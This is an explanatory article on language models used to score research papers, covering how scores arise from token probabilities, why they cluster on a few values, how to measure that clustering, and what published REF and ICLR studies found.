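# Language models as judges of research quality: why their scores cluster on a few values

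## How a language model is asked to score research

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to evaluate a text, in this case by giving a research paper a numerical score. LLM judges appeal to universities, funders and conferences because having experts read papers is slow and expensive, while a model can score any paper within seconds. But models often give most papers the same one or two scores, whatever the papers' merit, a problem called score collapse. Understanding how it can happen requires knowing what the model is given and how it produces a score.

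### One request

*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) asked ChatGPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from that year, to grade journal articles from 1* to 4* based on their titles and abstracts. The scale comes from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels assess universities' research.

The request had two parts. The system prompt, which was the same for every article in a broad area of research, began "You are an academic expert" and continued with a lightly adapted version of the guidance that the human REF assessors had used. It defined three criteria and four grades and listed signs of quality, such as the scale and logistical difficulty of the research. The user prompt was "Score this journal article:" followed by the title, the word "Abstract" and the abstract itself. The model typically replied with several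 paragraphs of assessment that included a star rating, nearly always a whole number, and a program extracted the rating from the text.

Later studies mostly keep the long part and change the short one. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports experiments in which Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights, had to answer with only a score. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) instead asked Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for a short report and a score on each criterion before the overall score. He allowed fractional scores and averaged five runs.

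Most of this work uses only titles and abstracts, because adding the full text has not brought the scores closer to those of experts. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model that does as well from the abstract as from the full text is guessing the paper's quality rather than evaluating it.

### Where the number comes from

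A language model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters: a word, a piece of a word, a digit. In one reply printed by Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, the answer "Score: 3*" took five tokens, and the "3" was the fourth of them. The model produces tokens one at a time. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities:

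$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user can usually set. Suppose that $T = 1$ and that only three tokens have a non-negligible probability at the position of the score: "2" with a logit of 0, "3" with 2.77 and "4" with 1.10. The exponentials are about 1, 16 and 3, which add to 20. Dividing by 20 gives 0.05 for 2*, 0.80 for 3* and 0.15 for 4*. These three probabilities are the per-paper score distribution.

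There are three ways to get a score from the model's probabilities. The first is to take the most probable value, the modal score, which is 3. The second is to sample, drawing a value at random according to the probabilities, which gives 3 with probability 0.80, 4 with probability 0.15 and 2 with probability 0.05. The third is to compute the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities: 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.15 = 3.10.

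The choice matters when comparing papers. Suppose a second paper has the mirror image of the first paper's distribution: 0.15 for 2*, 0.80 for 3* and 0.05 for 4*. Both papers have a modal score of 3, so the mode cannot separate them. The second paper's expected score is 2.90, which puts it below the first. With one random draw for each paper, the two tie about 66% of the time, come out in the right order 26% of the time and in the wrong order 8%. Averaging repeated draws brings the result closer to the expected score, which is why Thelwall and Yaghi sent every article to the model 30 times. Some providers also let users read the token probabilities directly.

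Temperature changes the distribution before anyone draws from it. A low temperature piles probability onto the favourite and a high one spreads it out. In the limit of zero, sampling becomes the same thing as taking the most probable token. For the first paper above:

| Temperature | 2* | 3* | 4* | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.962 | 0.034 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 3.10 |
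| 2 | 0.149 | 0.594 | 0.257 | 3.11 |

Langfeldt and colleagues left ChatGPT at its default temperature of 1, so each score was a random draw, and they averaged 30 scores per article.

Each token depends on all the text before it, including text the model has just written. If the model writes an assessment before giving a score, the probabilities at the score position depend on that assessment, and a second run with a different assessment can produce a different distribution. The assumption that each paper has one score distribution is therefore most accurate when the model gives the number straight away.

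### With and without examples

The request described so far is a zero-shot prompt because it contains no scored examples. A k-shot (or few-shot) prompt places k scored examples before the paper to be judged. The model conditions on these examples as part of its input, and its weights do not change.

Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, gave the model four example articles, one at each star level. Each example began "This article scores", followed by the score, the title and the abstract, and a row of symbols marked its end. They also considered showing only a 1* and a 4* article, to mark the ends of the scale, or only a 3* and a 4*, since those grades are the most common. They chose all four levels partly because one of an evaluator's aims is to find the rare weak article.

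### Stars and conference ratings

Most of the evidence on journal articles uses the REF scale. REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results* (2022) defines the levels in terms of three criteria taken together:

| Grade | Quality in terms of originality, significance and rigour |
|---|---|
| 4* | world-leading |
| 3* | internationally excellent, but short of the highest standards |
| 2* | recognised internationally |
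| 1* | recognised nationally |

Originality is roughly how important and innovative the work's contribution is. Significance is the influence the work has had, or could have, on scholarship, policy or practice. Rigour covers its intellectual coherence and the soundness of its methods. The official scale also has an "unclassified" level for work below 1*, but Thelwall and Yaghi's four-grade prompt omits that level.

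Universities chose which outputs to submit, between one and five for each member of staff, and they chose good ones, so the papers on this scale are not a representative sample of research. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) reports an average REF score of 3.10 across 34 fields. A model that answers 3* most of the time may therefore be about right on average and still be useless for judging which articles are better.

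The other main setting is the machine-learning conference, where reviewers rate submissions before publication, commonly from 1 to 10. These papers often come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) describes ICLR as a pioneer in showing reviewers LLM evaluations of submitted papers. Besides using a different scale from the REF, conference reviewers have to decide whether a paper should be accepted, and the pool includes papers that will be rejected.

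### What the scores are checked against

Testing an LLM judge requires reference scores, meaning human scores for the same papers. Two senior researchers scored each article in the REF, but the organisers destroyed the scores of individual outputs and published only the percentage of each submission at each level. According to Research Professional News' *Research England cites legal reasons for deleting scores given to individual outputs*, the funding body gave legal reasons for the deletion, and researchers objected that it had hampered evidence-based planning of the next exercise.

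Researchers therefore give each article a proxy score, which is the average for the submission it came from (roughly a university department). If 90% of a department's outputs got 4* and 10% got 3*, each of its articles gets 3.9.

Using a department's average score as a proxy for the score of each of its articles weakens correlations. Suppose department A has one 4* article and one 3* article, while department B has one 3* and one 2*. The proxy is 3.5 for both of A's articles and 2.5 for both of B's. A judge that scored all four articles perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the proxy, because the proxy is the same for every article in a department. Thelwall and Yaghi estimated this upper limit for real fields by drawing simulated article scores from each department's published percentages and correlating them with the departmental averages, repeating the process 1,000 times.

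The way researchers pick the articles matters just as much. Thelwall and Yaghi mostly took 100 articles from the highest-scoring departments in a field and 100 from the lowest, and got correlations as high as 0.78, in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, though clinical medicine came out at −0.12. When Thelwall compared models on articles from the whole range of departments, ChatGPT-4o mini, which both studies used, averaged 0.252. A large part of the gap probably comes from the sampling. Averaging both the model's scores and the quality scores by department raises the correlation, which reached 0.905 with ChatGPT-5 mini in Thelwall's *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (2026). That result is about ranking departments and gives little assurance about any single article.

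The proxy can also overstate how well a model judges research. Thelwall and Yaghi point out that strong departments may coach their staff to present their work well in abstracts, so a model could be picking up the effects of coaching. REF results are also public, so a model could match them in other ways.

Thelwall and Mohammadi built a dataset to get around the missing scores, and several of the experiments on prompts and examples use it. They drew 500 articles from each of six health and life science fields, which left 2,780 after duplicates were removed. Each article has both a departmental average and a score of its own. Thelwall assigned the individual scores himself before any of the model tests, using the REF criteria, and adjusted them so that the average in each field resembled the official one. He specializes in measuring research, not in any of the six fields, so these scores are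 one outsider's opinions. Across all six fields, the best single model correlated at 0.43 with his scores and at 0.34 with the departmental averages. This gap would be expected if the departmental proxy dampens correlations, but it would also appear if a non-specialist and a language model respond to the same surface features of an abstract.

Direct expert scores are rare, and the available sets are small. Langfeldt and colleagues obtained confidential ratings for 58 articles from one department at the University of Sheffield. Two colleagues had read each article, and a senior team had agreed the final rating. That is enough articles to show a moderate correlation, but not to rank prompts that differ slightly.

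For conference papers, by contrast, the individual scores are available, but each paper has several and they disagree. If three reviewers give a submission 3, 6 and 8, the usual reference score is the average, 5.7, which none of them gave. A model that misses that average by a point may be no further from it than a fourth reviewer would have been.

### Measuring agreement

Four measures recur in these studies. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the papers in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's score and the human one, whether the model scored too high or too low. Root mean squared error squares those distances, averages them and takes the square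 root, so large errors count for more.

The same scores can do well on correlation and badly on error, or the reverse. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* gives an example of four articles with human scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and averaged model scores of 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. Both correlations are 1, but the mean absolute error is 0.8 and the root mean squared error is 0.98, which are large errors on a four-point scale. Conversely, a judge that gives every paper a 3 will have fairly small errors on papers that experts mostly rated 3 or 4, but its rank correlation is undefined because its scores don't put the papers in any order.

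Thelwall and his co-authors therefore report Spearman's coefficient and treat accuracy as irrelevant. This is reasonable if the aim is to rank papers, but less so if the aim is to decide whether a particular paper meets a fixed standard.

Most practical uses come down to ranking. Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment* describes a report, led by the University of Bristol, which found that some UK universities already use generative AI to assess research quality, in a system that guides how about £2 billion of public money is distributed each year. Suppose a department wants to submit the best 25 of its 100 articles, and the judge gives 4* to four of them, 3* to ninety and 2* to six. The department can pick the four and drop the six, but it must choose the remaining 21 from ninety articles with the same score. A funder would have the same problem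 if it used these scores to weed out the weakest half of its applications before experts read the rest.

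## Checking whether the scores have collapsed

When a department finds that ninety of its articles are tied, the cause could be the model or the program that reads the model's answers. The program is easier to check, so it makes sense to start there.

### Reading the scores correctly

A model asked for one score often returns something else. In *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text*, Thelwall (2025) asked three mid-sized models (Magistral, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B) for REF scores and collected 1,446 replies. Some replies ran two scores together. One reply gave the article 95, another graded it 4/5, and another described it only as world leading. Thelwall scored each reply by hand, using the overall score if there was one and the average of the originality, significance and rigour scores if the reply had only those three. Otherwise he recorded the score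 as missing.

ChatGPT 4.1-mini, using a simple extraction prompt, agreed with Thelwall on 72.6% of the replies. In one of its mistakes, the reply began with 3* and then listed 4/5 for each criterion, and ChatGPT returned 3.6. Thelwall picked these replies from more than 60,000 to be as difficult and varied as possible, so the error rate on an ordinary batch should be much lower.

Extraction errors can make the scores look more or less varied than they were. Averaging the criterion scores creates values that the model never gave. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, only four of Llama 4 Scout's 161,240 scores were not whole numbers, and all four came from the extraction program's averaging. Clipping makes the scores look less varied by replacing any number outside the scale with the nearest end of the scale. Sato, Kim and colleagues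 (2026) used this rule in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, and it would give the article with a score of 95 a 4*. A program that fills in missing scores with a default of 3 would be worst, because it would create a cluster at 3 that the model did not produce.

Missing scores should be counted separately because they aren't spread randomly across articles. When the shortest prompts in the Gemma 3 experiments asked for only a score, the model often began a written report anyway, and the ten-token limit cut it off before it gave a usable score. The same articles tended to fail in all ten runs. Depending on the wording, between 161 and 1,931 of the 2,780 articles got a score. The highest correlation for any Gemma 3 prompt, 0.471, came from the prompt that produced scores for only 161 articles, while no prompt that produced scores for the full set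 got above 0.40. A fair comparison of prompts uses only the articles that all of them scored.

Reading a hundred or so replies next to the extracted numbers, including every reply with an unusual value, will catch most of these problems.

### The histogram

The next step is to count how often each score occurs. In one set of whole-number scores from Gemma 3 27B, 102 articles got 2*, 2,643 got 3* and 35 got 4*. None got 1*, although about 1% of the human scores were 1*. The model never gave a 1* in any experiment with this dataset, across 58 prompts with ten runs each (about 1.6 million requests), even though some prompts asked for the lowest score that the article might get.

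The simplest summary of a histogram is the share of the modal score, here 2,643 out of 2,780, or 95.1%. The number of distinct values, here three, is also worth reporting, but it can mislead when some of the values are very rare. Entropy takes account of all the frequencies at once:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of papers with score $k$. Entropy is 0 bits if every paper gets the same score, and on a four-point scale it reaches its maximum of 2 bits if each score goes to a quarter of the papers. For the Gemma 3 histogram, the three terms are 0.17 for 2*, 0.07 for 3* and 0.08 for 4*, which add up to 0.32 bits. Two to the power of 0.32 is about 1.25, so the model effectively used about 1.25 of the scale's four points.

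Kurtosis measures how sharply the scores pile up around one value compared with how far the rest stray:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and large and positive for a tall spike with a few scores far from it. For the Gemma 3 histogram, it is about 17.

The same study printed histograms for two other kinds of prompt, one that listed half-stars among the options and one that allowed any value between the whole stars. The measures can be worked out for all three:

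| Scores allowed | Distinct values | Modal score and share | Entropy (bits) | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stars | 3 | 3*, 95.1% | 0.32 | 0.22 | 16.9 |
| Half-stars | 4 | 3*, 58.3% | 1.31 | 0.33 | −0.2 |
| Any value between | 17 | 2.7*, 29.9% | 2.62 | 0.27 | 0.9 |

Letting the model choose any score, instead of limiting it to half-stars, doubled the entropy of its scores but lowered their standard deviation. The model used many more distinct values, but they were slightly less spread out. Checking for collapse therefore requires more than one measure.

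Sato and colleagues preferred kurtosis to variance because they wanted to detect scores concentrated on specific values, and variance only shows how narrow the whole distribution is. They had the chat versions of four small models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) rate translations from 0 to 9. For English to German, the kurtosis of the human scores was 1.48, while the models' ranged from 21 for Llama and Qwen to 128 for Gemma. Across models and language pairs, scores with higher kurtosis tended to correlate less with the human scores (the correlation between the two measures was −0.60). They suggest that users without human scores could choose a judge by the kurtosis of its scores.

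That seems risky, because English to German was also the pair with the most tightly bunched human scores, so part of the relationship may reflect how hard each language pair is to judge. Kurtosis can also miss a collapse. If a judge gives half the papers a 6 and the other half a 7, its scores have collapsed onto two values, yet their kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value. The collapse does show in their entropy, which is only 1 bit.

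Entropy has the opposite weakness, since a judge that chose scores uniformly at random would have nearly the maximum entropy. High entropy means that the scores could reflect differences in quality between papers, but only a comparison with human scores can show whether they do.

A narrow histogram may also be correct, if the papers are similar in quality. Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, had Google's Gemini Pro grade 246 articles and found that it discriminated poorly between them. But the articles all came from three leading information systems journals, so a good human judge might also have given them similar grades. Where human scores exist, their histogram should be shown next to the model's.

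### Four different faults

People complain of "compressed" or "inflated" scores as if they were one problem. There are at least four, and they need different remedies.

| Fault | How to detect it | Does rescaling repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too high overall | Average model score minus average human score | Yes |
| Too little spread | Model's standard deviation against the human one | Yes, except that ties remain |
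| Preference for particular numbers | Spikes and gaps between neighbouring values | No |
| Wrong order | Rank correlation | No |

Rescaling here means multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant, so that the average and standard deviation match those of the human scores. It cannot change the order of the papers or separate tied ones. After any rescaling of the whole-star Gemma 3 scores, 2,643 articles still share one value.

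The average and the spread of scores vary separately from model to model. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) reports several models' ratings of more than 1,000 economics papers. LLaMA's ratings averaged 5.72 with a standard deviation of 0.56, and Claude's averaged 4.77 with a standard deviation of 0.69. Someone who only wants a ranking could ignore the difference of almost a point between the averages, but it would matter a great deal that LLaMA's ratings were also the least sensitive to the rank of the journal.

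Low spread is often called central tendency bias. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which concerns clinical scoring, cites several studies in which LLM judges avoided the ends of the scale and compressed their scores towards the centre. When LLMs judge research papers, their most common score is usually above the midpoint, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 4, so "centre" is not quite the right word.

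Numerical bias, a preference for particular numbers, is easiest to see on a fine-grained scale. When Gemma 3 could choose its own values, it gave 2.7 to 832 articles, 2.8 to 73, 2.9 to none, 3.0 to 818, 3.1 to 31 and 3.2 to 460. It never used 3.4 or 3.5. It is implausible that none of the 2,780 articles merited a 2.9, so at least some of this pattern must come from the model's preference for certain numbers.

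*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) also measures a model's preference for certain scores, but without showing it any papers to judge. The method starts with 100 paraphrases of a request for a random number within the scale, discards the unreliable ones, records the probability that the model puts on each number and averages these probabilities over the remaining prompts. A second version puts the instructions for the evaluation task before the request, because the preference may depend on the task. If a judge gives most papers a 7 and also favours 7 when asked for a random number, the papers are probably not the reason for the 7s.

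For selecting papers, the fault that matters most is ranking them in the wrong order. The histogram can't show this, because it would stay the same if the scores were shuffled among the papers.

### The constant-answer baseline

Human scores often cluster on a few values, so a judge can look accurate by always giving the most common score. Suppose experts gave 4* to 20 of 100 articles, 3* to 70 and 2* to 10. A judge that answers 3* every time agrees with them on 70% of the articles and has a mean absolute error of 0.30.

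Now take a judge that tries to tell the articles apart. It gives 4* to 15 of the 20 best articles and 3* to the other five. Of the seventy 3* articles, it gives 4* to 20, 3* to 40 and 2* to 10. It gives 2* to eight of the ten weakest and 3* to the other two. This judge agrees with the experts on only 63% of the articles and has a mean absolute error of 0.37, so it does worse than the constant answer on both measures. But the experts also gave 4* to 15 of the 35 articles it scored 4*, or 43%, compared with 20% for articles picked at random. This would make it much more useful than the constant answer to a department choosing what to submit.

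Any report of a judge's accuracy or error should include the result of giving every paper the same score. That score should be the one that does best on the measure used: the most common human score for exact agreement, the median for mean absolute error, and the average for root mean squared error. A judge that does no better than this may still rank papers well, but its accuracy or error is not evidence that it distinguishes between them.

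The baseline also shows why low spread is not always a fault. Let the human scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and let the model's scores have a Pearson correlation of $r$ with them. If one rescales the model's scores to match the human average and standard deviation, the mean squared error is

$$2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

Giving every paper the average score has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, so the rescaled scores do better only if $r$ is above 0.5. Many of the correlations for research papers are lower than that. At $r = 0.4$, the rescaled scores have an error of $1.2\sigma^2$. A different rescaling, which minimises squared error, gives the scores a standard deviation of only $r\sigma$, or 40% of the human spread when $r = 0.4$. Scores that correlate weakly with human scores should therefore stay close to the average if the aim is to keep errors small. Such scores have collapsed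 only if the small differences that remain don't put the papers in a useful order.

### Compressed ratings in peer review

Conference submissions give a clearer test than REF articles because they include work that reviewers rejected. Models tend to rate these submissions highly. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) tested open-weight models and found average ratings ranging from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10.

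In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference. The prompt told the model to be critical and included a reference paper for each possible rating. Even so, most of its ratings fell between 5 and 8, and they averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers. Of the 168 ICLR papers with a human average of about 6, the model gave 95 an 8, 47 a 6, 24 a 5 and two a 3. ICLR allowed only ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the absence of 7s is not numerical bias.

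In the study's most alarming result, 479 of 500 rejected papers got a rating of at least 5, the acceptance threshold the researchers had derived from human ratings. This mainly reflects how high the judge's ratings were overall. If a judge rates everything more than a point higher than people do, nearly every paper will pass a threshold based on human ratings, and a higher threshold might separate the papers better.

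Zhu and colleagues also conclude that GPT-5-mini inflates weak papers but is better calibrated on strong ones, though a judge that gave every paper the same score could show a similar pattern. The model scored ICLR papers 2.48 points above the human average when that average was 3.5, and 0.34 points below it when it was 7.5. A judge that gave every paper 6.9 would be 3.4 points too high for the first group and 0.6 too low for the second. The model's own averages are more informative. They rose from about 6.0 for the first group to 7.2 for the second, an increase of 1.2 points compared with 4 for the human ratings, so the model did distinguish between the groups, but on a much narrower scale.

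Telling the model to be a tough evaluator lowered its ratings and made them more alike. With the reference papers, half of the ratings were 8 and 32% were 6. With the instruction to be tough, only 7% were 8 and 73% were 6.

GPT-4o did worse when Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had it write complete reviews of 540 ICLR 2025 papers for *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. They grouped the papers by quality, as judged by human reviewers. GPT-4o's ratings were almost all between 6 and 7 in every group and barely rose from the weakest papers to the strongest. They were about 1.6 points above the human ratings on papers written without detectable LLM help, and 2.2 points above on papers written with it. The researchers chose GPT-4o over GPT-5 because the original reviews might be in GPT-5's training data.

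Reviews by people who had used an LLM were much less compressed. Sharma and colleagues identified these reviews by their vocabulary and found that their ratings were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers' on the weakest papers and nearly the same on medium and strong ones. It is not known whether these reviewers overruled the model's rating or never asked for one.

### Level, error and order in 7,083 submissions

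*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, by Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), separates these faults best. They had four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) review 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024 under a standard prompt. Each submission had three to five human reviews. They then had DeepSeek-V3.2 review the same papers with ten different prompts.

Five of these prompts built on one another. V1 contained the paper and the review form. V2 added reviewer guidelines, and V3 added guidance on conduct and ethics. V4 added the selective outlook of an Area Chair, the senior reviewer who recommends whether to accept a paper, and an instruction to choose the lower rating when undecided. V5 added historical score patterns and an instruction to form a preliminary rating, then usually lower it by about one point, or by up to two if there were noticeable weaknesses.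 The other five prompts varied the reviewer's tone and depth.

For each prompt, the researchers compared the model's overall rating with the average human rating of the same paper:

| Prompt | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the differences | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, review form | 1.460 | 1.157 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| V3, with guidelines and ethics | 1.399 | 1.148 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
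| V4, with Area Chair guidance | 0.199 | 1.153 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| V5, with history and marking down | 0.052 | 1.183 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
| Critical tone | 0.748 | 1.146 | 1.115 | 0.403 |
| Standard, balanced tone | 1.330 | 1.127 | 1.464 | 0.423 |

Choosing a prompt by its average rating alone would favour V5, which almost exactly matches the human average but has the worst rank correlation of all ten prompts. The standard prompt had the best rank correlation, although its ratings were 1.33 points too high.

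The Area Chair guidance mostly lowered all the ratings by a similar amount. It cut the mean difference from 1.460 to 0.199 and the mean absolute error by 40%, but the standard deviation of the differences hardly changed. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, subtracting 1.46 points from every V1 rating would give a mean absolute error of about 0.92, slightly better than V4. The order of the papers was nearly the same before and after the guidance, with correlations of 0.377 and 0.387.

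A constant answer would not have been far behind. Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict the average human rating from the paper. It had a mean absolute error of 0.790 and accounted for 36.9% of the variance in the ratings. Together these figures give an estimate of the constant-answer error:

$$\frac{0.790}{\sqrt{1-0.369}} \approx 0.99$$

This estimate assumes that SciBERT's errors and the human ratings have similarly shaped distributions. If so, giving every submission the average rating would produce an error only about 5% higher than V4's 0.942 and far lower than V1's 1.577. Yet both prompts ranked the papers considerably better than chance.

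Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so the fair comparison is between the model and individual reviewers. Two human reviewers of the same paper differed by 1.397 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 with V1 differed from a single human reviewer by 1.831, or 31% more. Much of that excess presumably comes from the model's ratings being too high overall. For presentation quality, which reviewers score separately from 1 to 4, the model differed from a reviewer no more than another reviewer did.

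Small disagreement can be as misleading as small error. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the model's ratings were closer to the human reviewers' than those were to each other, with an average difference of 0.614 against 0.783. But the model's ratings stayed near the usual human values and had essentially no relation to which papers the reviewers felt sure about, with a rank correlation of 0.008 with the reviewers' average confidence.

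DeepSeek may not be much worse than a single human reviewer at ranking papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared scores from single human reviews at the same conference with the average of each paper's other reviews and found a Pearson correlation of 0.412. An LLM reviewer from the company Sakana AI reached 0.161. DeepSeek's 0.423 is only loosely comparable, because the papers, the type of correlation coefficient and the reference scores all differ, but the comparison suggests that disagreement among reviewers limits how high any judge's correlation can go.

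Matching the overall level and spread did not make the ratings comparable across fields. After Qin and colleagues rescaled each model's ratings, all four models still rated papers in learning theory too low, by 0.36 to 0.62 points, and papers on the societal and ethical side of AI too high. Papers with long titles also did better with the models than with people. The gap between model and human ratings differed by 0.74 to 0.91 points between the third of papers with the longest titles and the third with the shortest, after adjustment for author characteristics, research area, review conditions and SciBERT's predicted rating. Titles also reflect content, so this doesn't prove that a longer title raises a paper's rating. But one correction for the whole conference would still leave some groups of papers at a disadvantage.

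Qin and colleagues tested the prompts on only one model and on papers from one conference. V4 and V5 each changed several instructions at once, so it is unclear whether the historical scores or the marking down worsened V5's ranking. Qin and colleagues also chose the standard prompt as the best using the same papers they evaluated it on, which may slightly overstate its performance.

### When percentile ranks are usable

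If the order of the scores is informative but their level and spread are not, the obvious remedy is to keep only the ranks. Langfeldt and colleagues recommend this for the departmental ratings from Sheffield. They argue that a score of 3.05 means almost nothing by itself but becomes useful once one knows that it is, say, in the top 10% of the model's scores for that set of articles. They considered a table for converting the model's scores to the full 1* to 4* range but rejected it because it was fairly arbitrary and lost information.

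Their data show that ranks can depend on very few answers. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the articles as PDFs, 1,657 of its 1,740 answers (95.2%) were 3. Only the other 83 answers, fewer than one and a half per article, could separate the 58 articles. With 30 runs per article, one answer of 4 in place of a 3 raises an article's average by only 0.033, but that could rank it above every article whose answers were all 3. The correlation with the departmental ratings was still positive, but it was among the lowest for the combinations of model and input they tried. ChatGPT-4o and 4o mini used more of the scale, with averages from 2.13 to nearly 4 across the inputs.

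Percentile ranks need scores with few ties. They would be useless for the whole-star Gemma 3 histogram, because the articles scored 3* occupy every position from the 4th percentile to the 99th. Averaging scores over repeated runs can break such ties, but it is worth checking that a second batch of runs puts the articles in roughly the same order. If it doesn't, the ranks may mostly reflect chance.

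The model's ranking also needs to be checked against human scores, using a sample of the same kind of papers as those being ranked. The Sheffield correlations come from articles that staff in one department put forward as their best work, and they may not hold for a funder's applications or a conference's submissions. Given the field differences at ICLR, ranking papers within a field is probably safer than ranking them across fields.

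A percentile only places a paper relative to the others in the set, so the lowest-ranked article in a strong department may still be internationally excellent. Ranks are enough for a department choosing 25 articles out of 100, but a conference that wants to accept every sound paper would also need human scores for some of the papers to find out where in the ranking the sound ones begin.

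## Why one score dominates when no examples are given

A judge that gives 95% of articles a 3* may be biased towards the number 3, or it may be cautious. If an abstract contains little evidence of how experts will rate an article, a score near the average is a good guess. So before looking for a bias, it helps to estimate how much clustering an unbiased but poorly informed judge would produce.

### How much clustering is reasonable

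Let $Y$ be an article's human score, $X$ everything the judge can learn from the text, and $f(X)$ the judge's answer. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)] + E\big[(E[Y\mid X]-f(X))^2\big]$$

The first part comes from articles that look the same to the judge but got different human scores, and no answer can reduce it. The second part is zero if the judge always answers with the conditional mean $E[Y\mid X]$, the average human score of all articles that look like the one being judged, so the conditional mean is the best prediction.

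These best predictions vary less than the scores themselves, because

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$$

$R^2$ is the first term on the right divided by the total variance. If the human scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the best predictions have variance $R^2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $R\sigma$. $R$ is also the correlation between these predictions and the human scores.

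Suppose the human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.1, about the REF average, and a standard deviation of 0.7. If experts round to whole stars, scores from 2.5 to 3.5 become 3*, which covers 52% of articles. If a judge's predictions correlate at 0.4 with the human scores, which is typical for this task, its best predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The edges of the 3* band are then 2.1 standard deviations below the mean and 1.4 above it, so 91% of the predictions round to 3*.

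| Score | Human scores | Best predictions, rounded | Most probable score | Gemma 3 27B, whole stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1* | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2* | 18% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 3* | 52% | 91% | 87% | 95% |
| 4* | 28% | 8% | 11% | 1% |

With a correlation of 0.2, nearly all the rounded predictions would be 3*. The share would fall to 75% at 0.6 and 62% at 0.8, so even a very good judge should use the middle of the scale more than the experts do.

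Rounding also discards information. In this example, it lowers the correlation between the predictions and the human scores from 0.40 to about 0.25, so the share of variance in the human scores that the predictions account for falls from 16% to 6%. Most of the information about which articles were better was in differences between predictions that were too small to remain after rounding.

Like the constant answer, such a judge would seem to inflate weak articles. On average, it would predict 2.92 for articles that experts scored 2 and 3.24 for articles they scored 4, because it can't distinguish most weak articles from ordinary ones. It isn't biased in the usual sense, since its predictions are right on average for each group of articles that look alike.

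LLM judges aren't told to minimise squared error, so the argument should not depend on that. With the same evidence, a judge that instead chose the most probable score for each article would choose 3* for about 87% of articles (fourth column of the table). When the evidence is weak, the most common score usually remains the most probable. Human scores of 3* are about 1.8 times as common as 4*, so an abstract has to be about 1.8 times as typical of 4* articles as of 3* articles before 4* becomes more probable. For 1* to become more probable than 3*, the abstract has to be about 47 times as typical of 1* articles as of 3* articles. An abstract would rarely provide such strong evidence, so this judge would almost never choose 1*.

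### What caution does not explain

Caution explains much of Gemma 3's scoring. When the model could give fractions of a star, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.27, and prompts of that kind had an average rank correlation of 0.38 with the human scores. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the best predictions at that correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.38 × 0.7 = 0.27. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the narrow spread of these scores was not a fault in itself.

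Caution explains the details of Gemma 3's scores less well. A cautious judge centred on 3.1 should give 4* about five times as often as 2*, but Gemma 3 gave 2* nearly three times as often as 4*. Caution also can't explain the spikes and gaps in the model's scores on the finer scale, since the best predictions should form a smooth hump.

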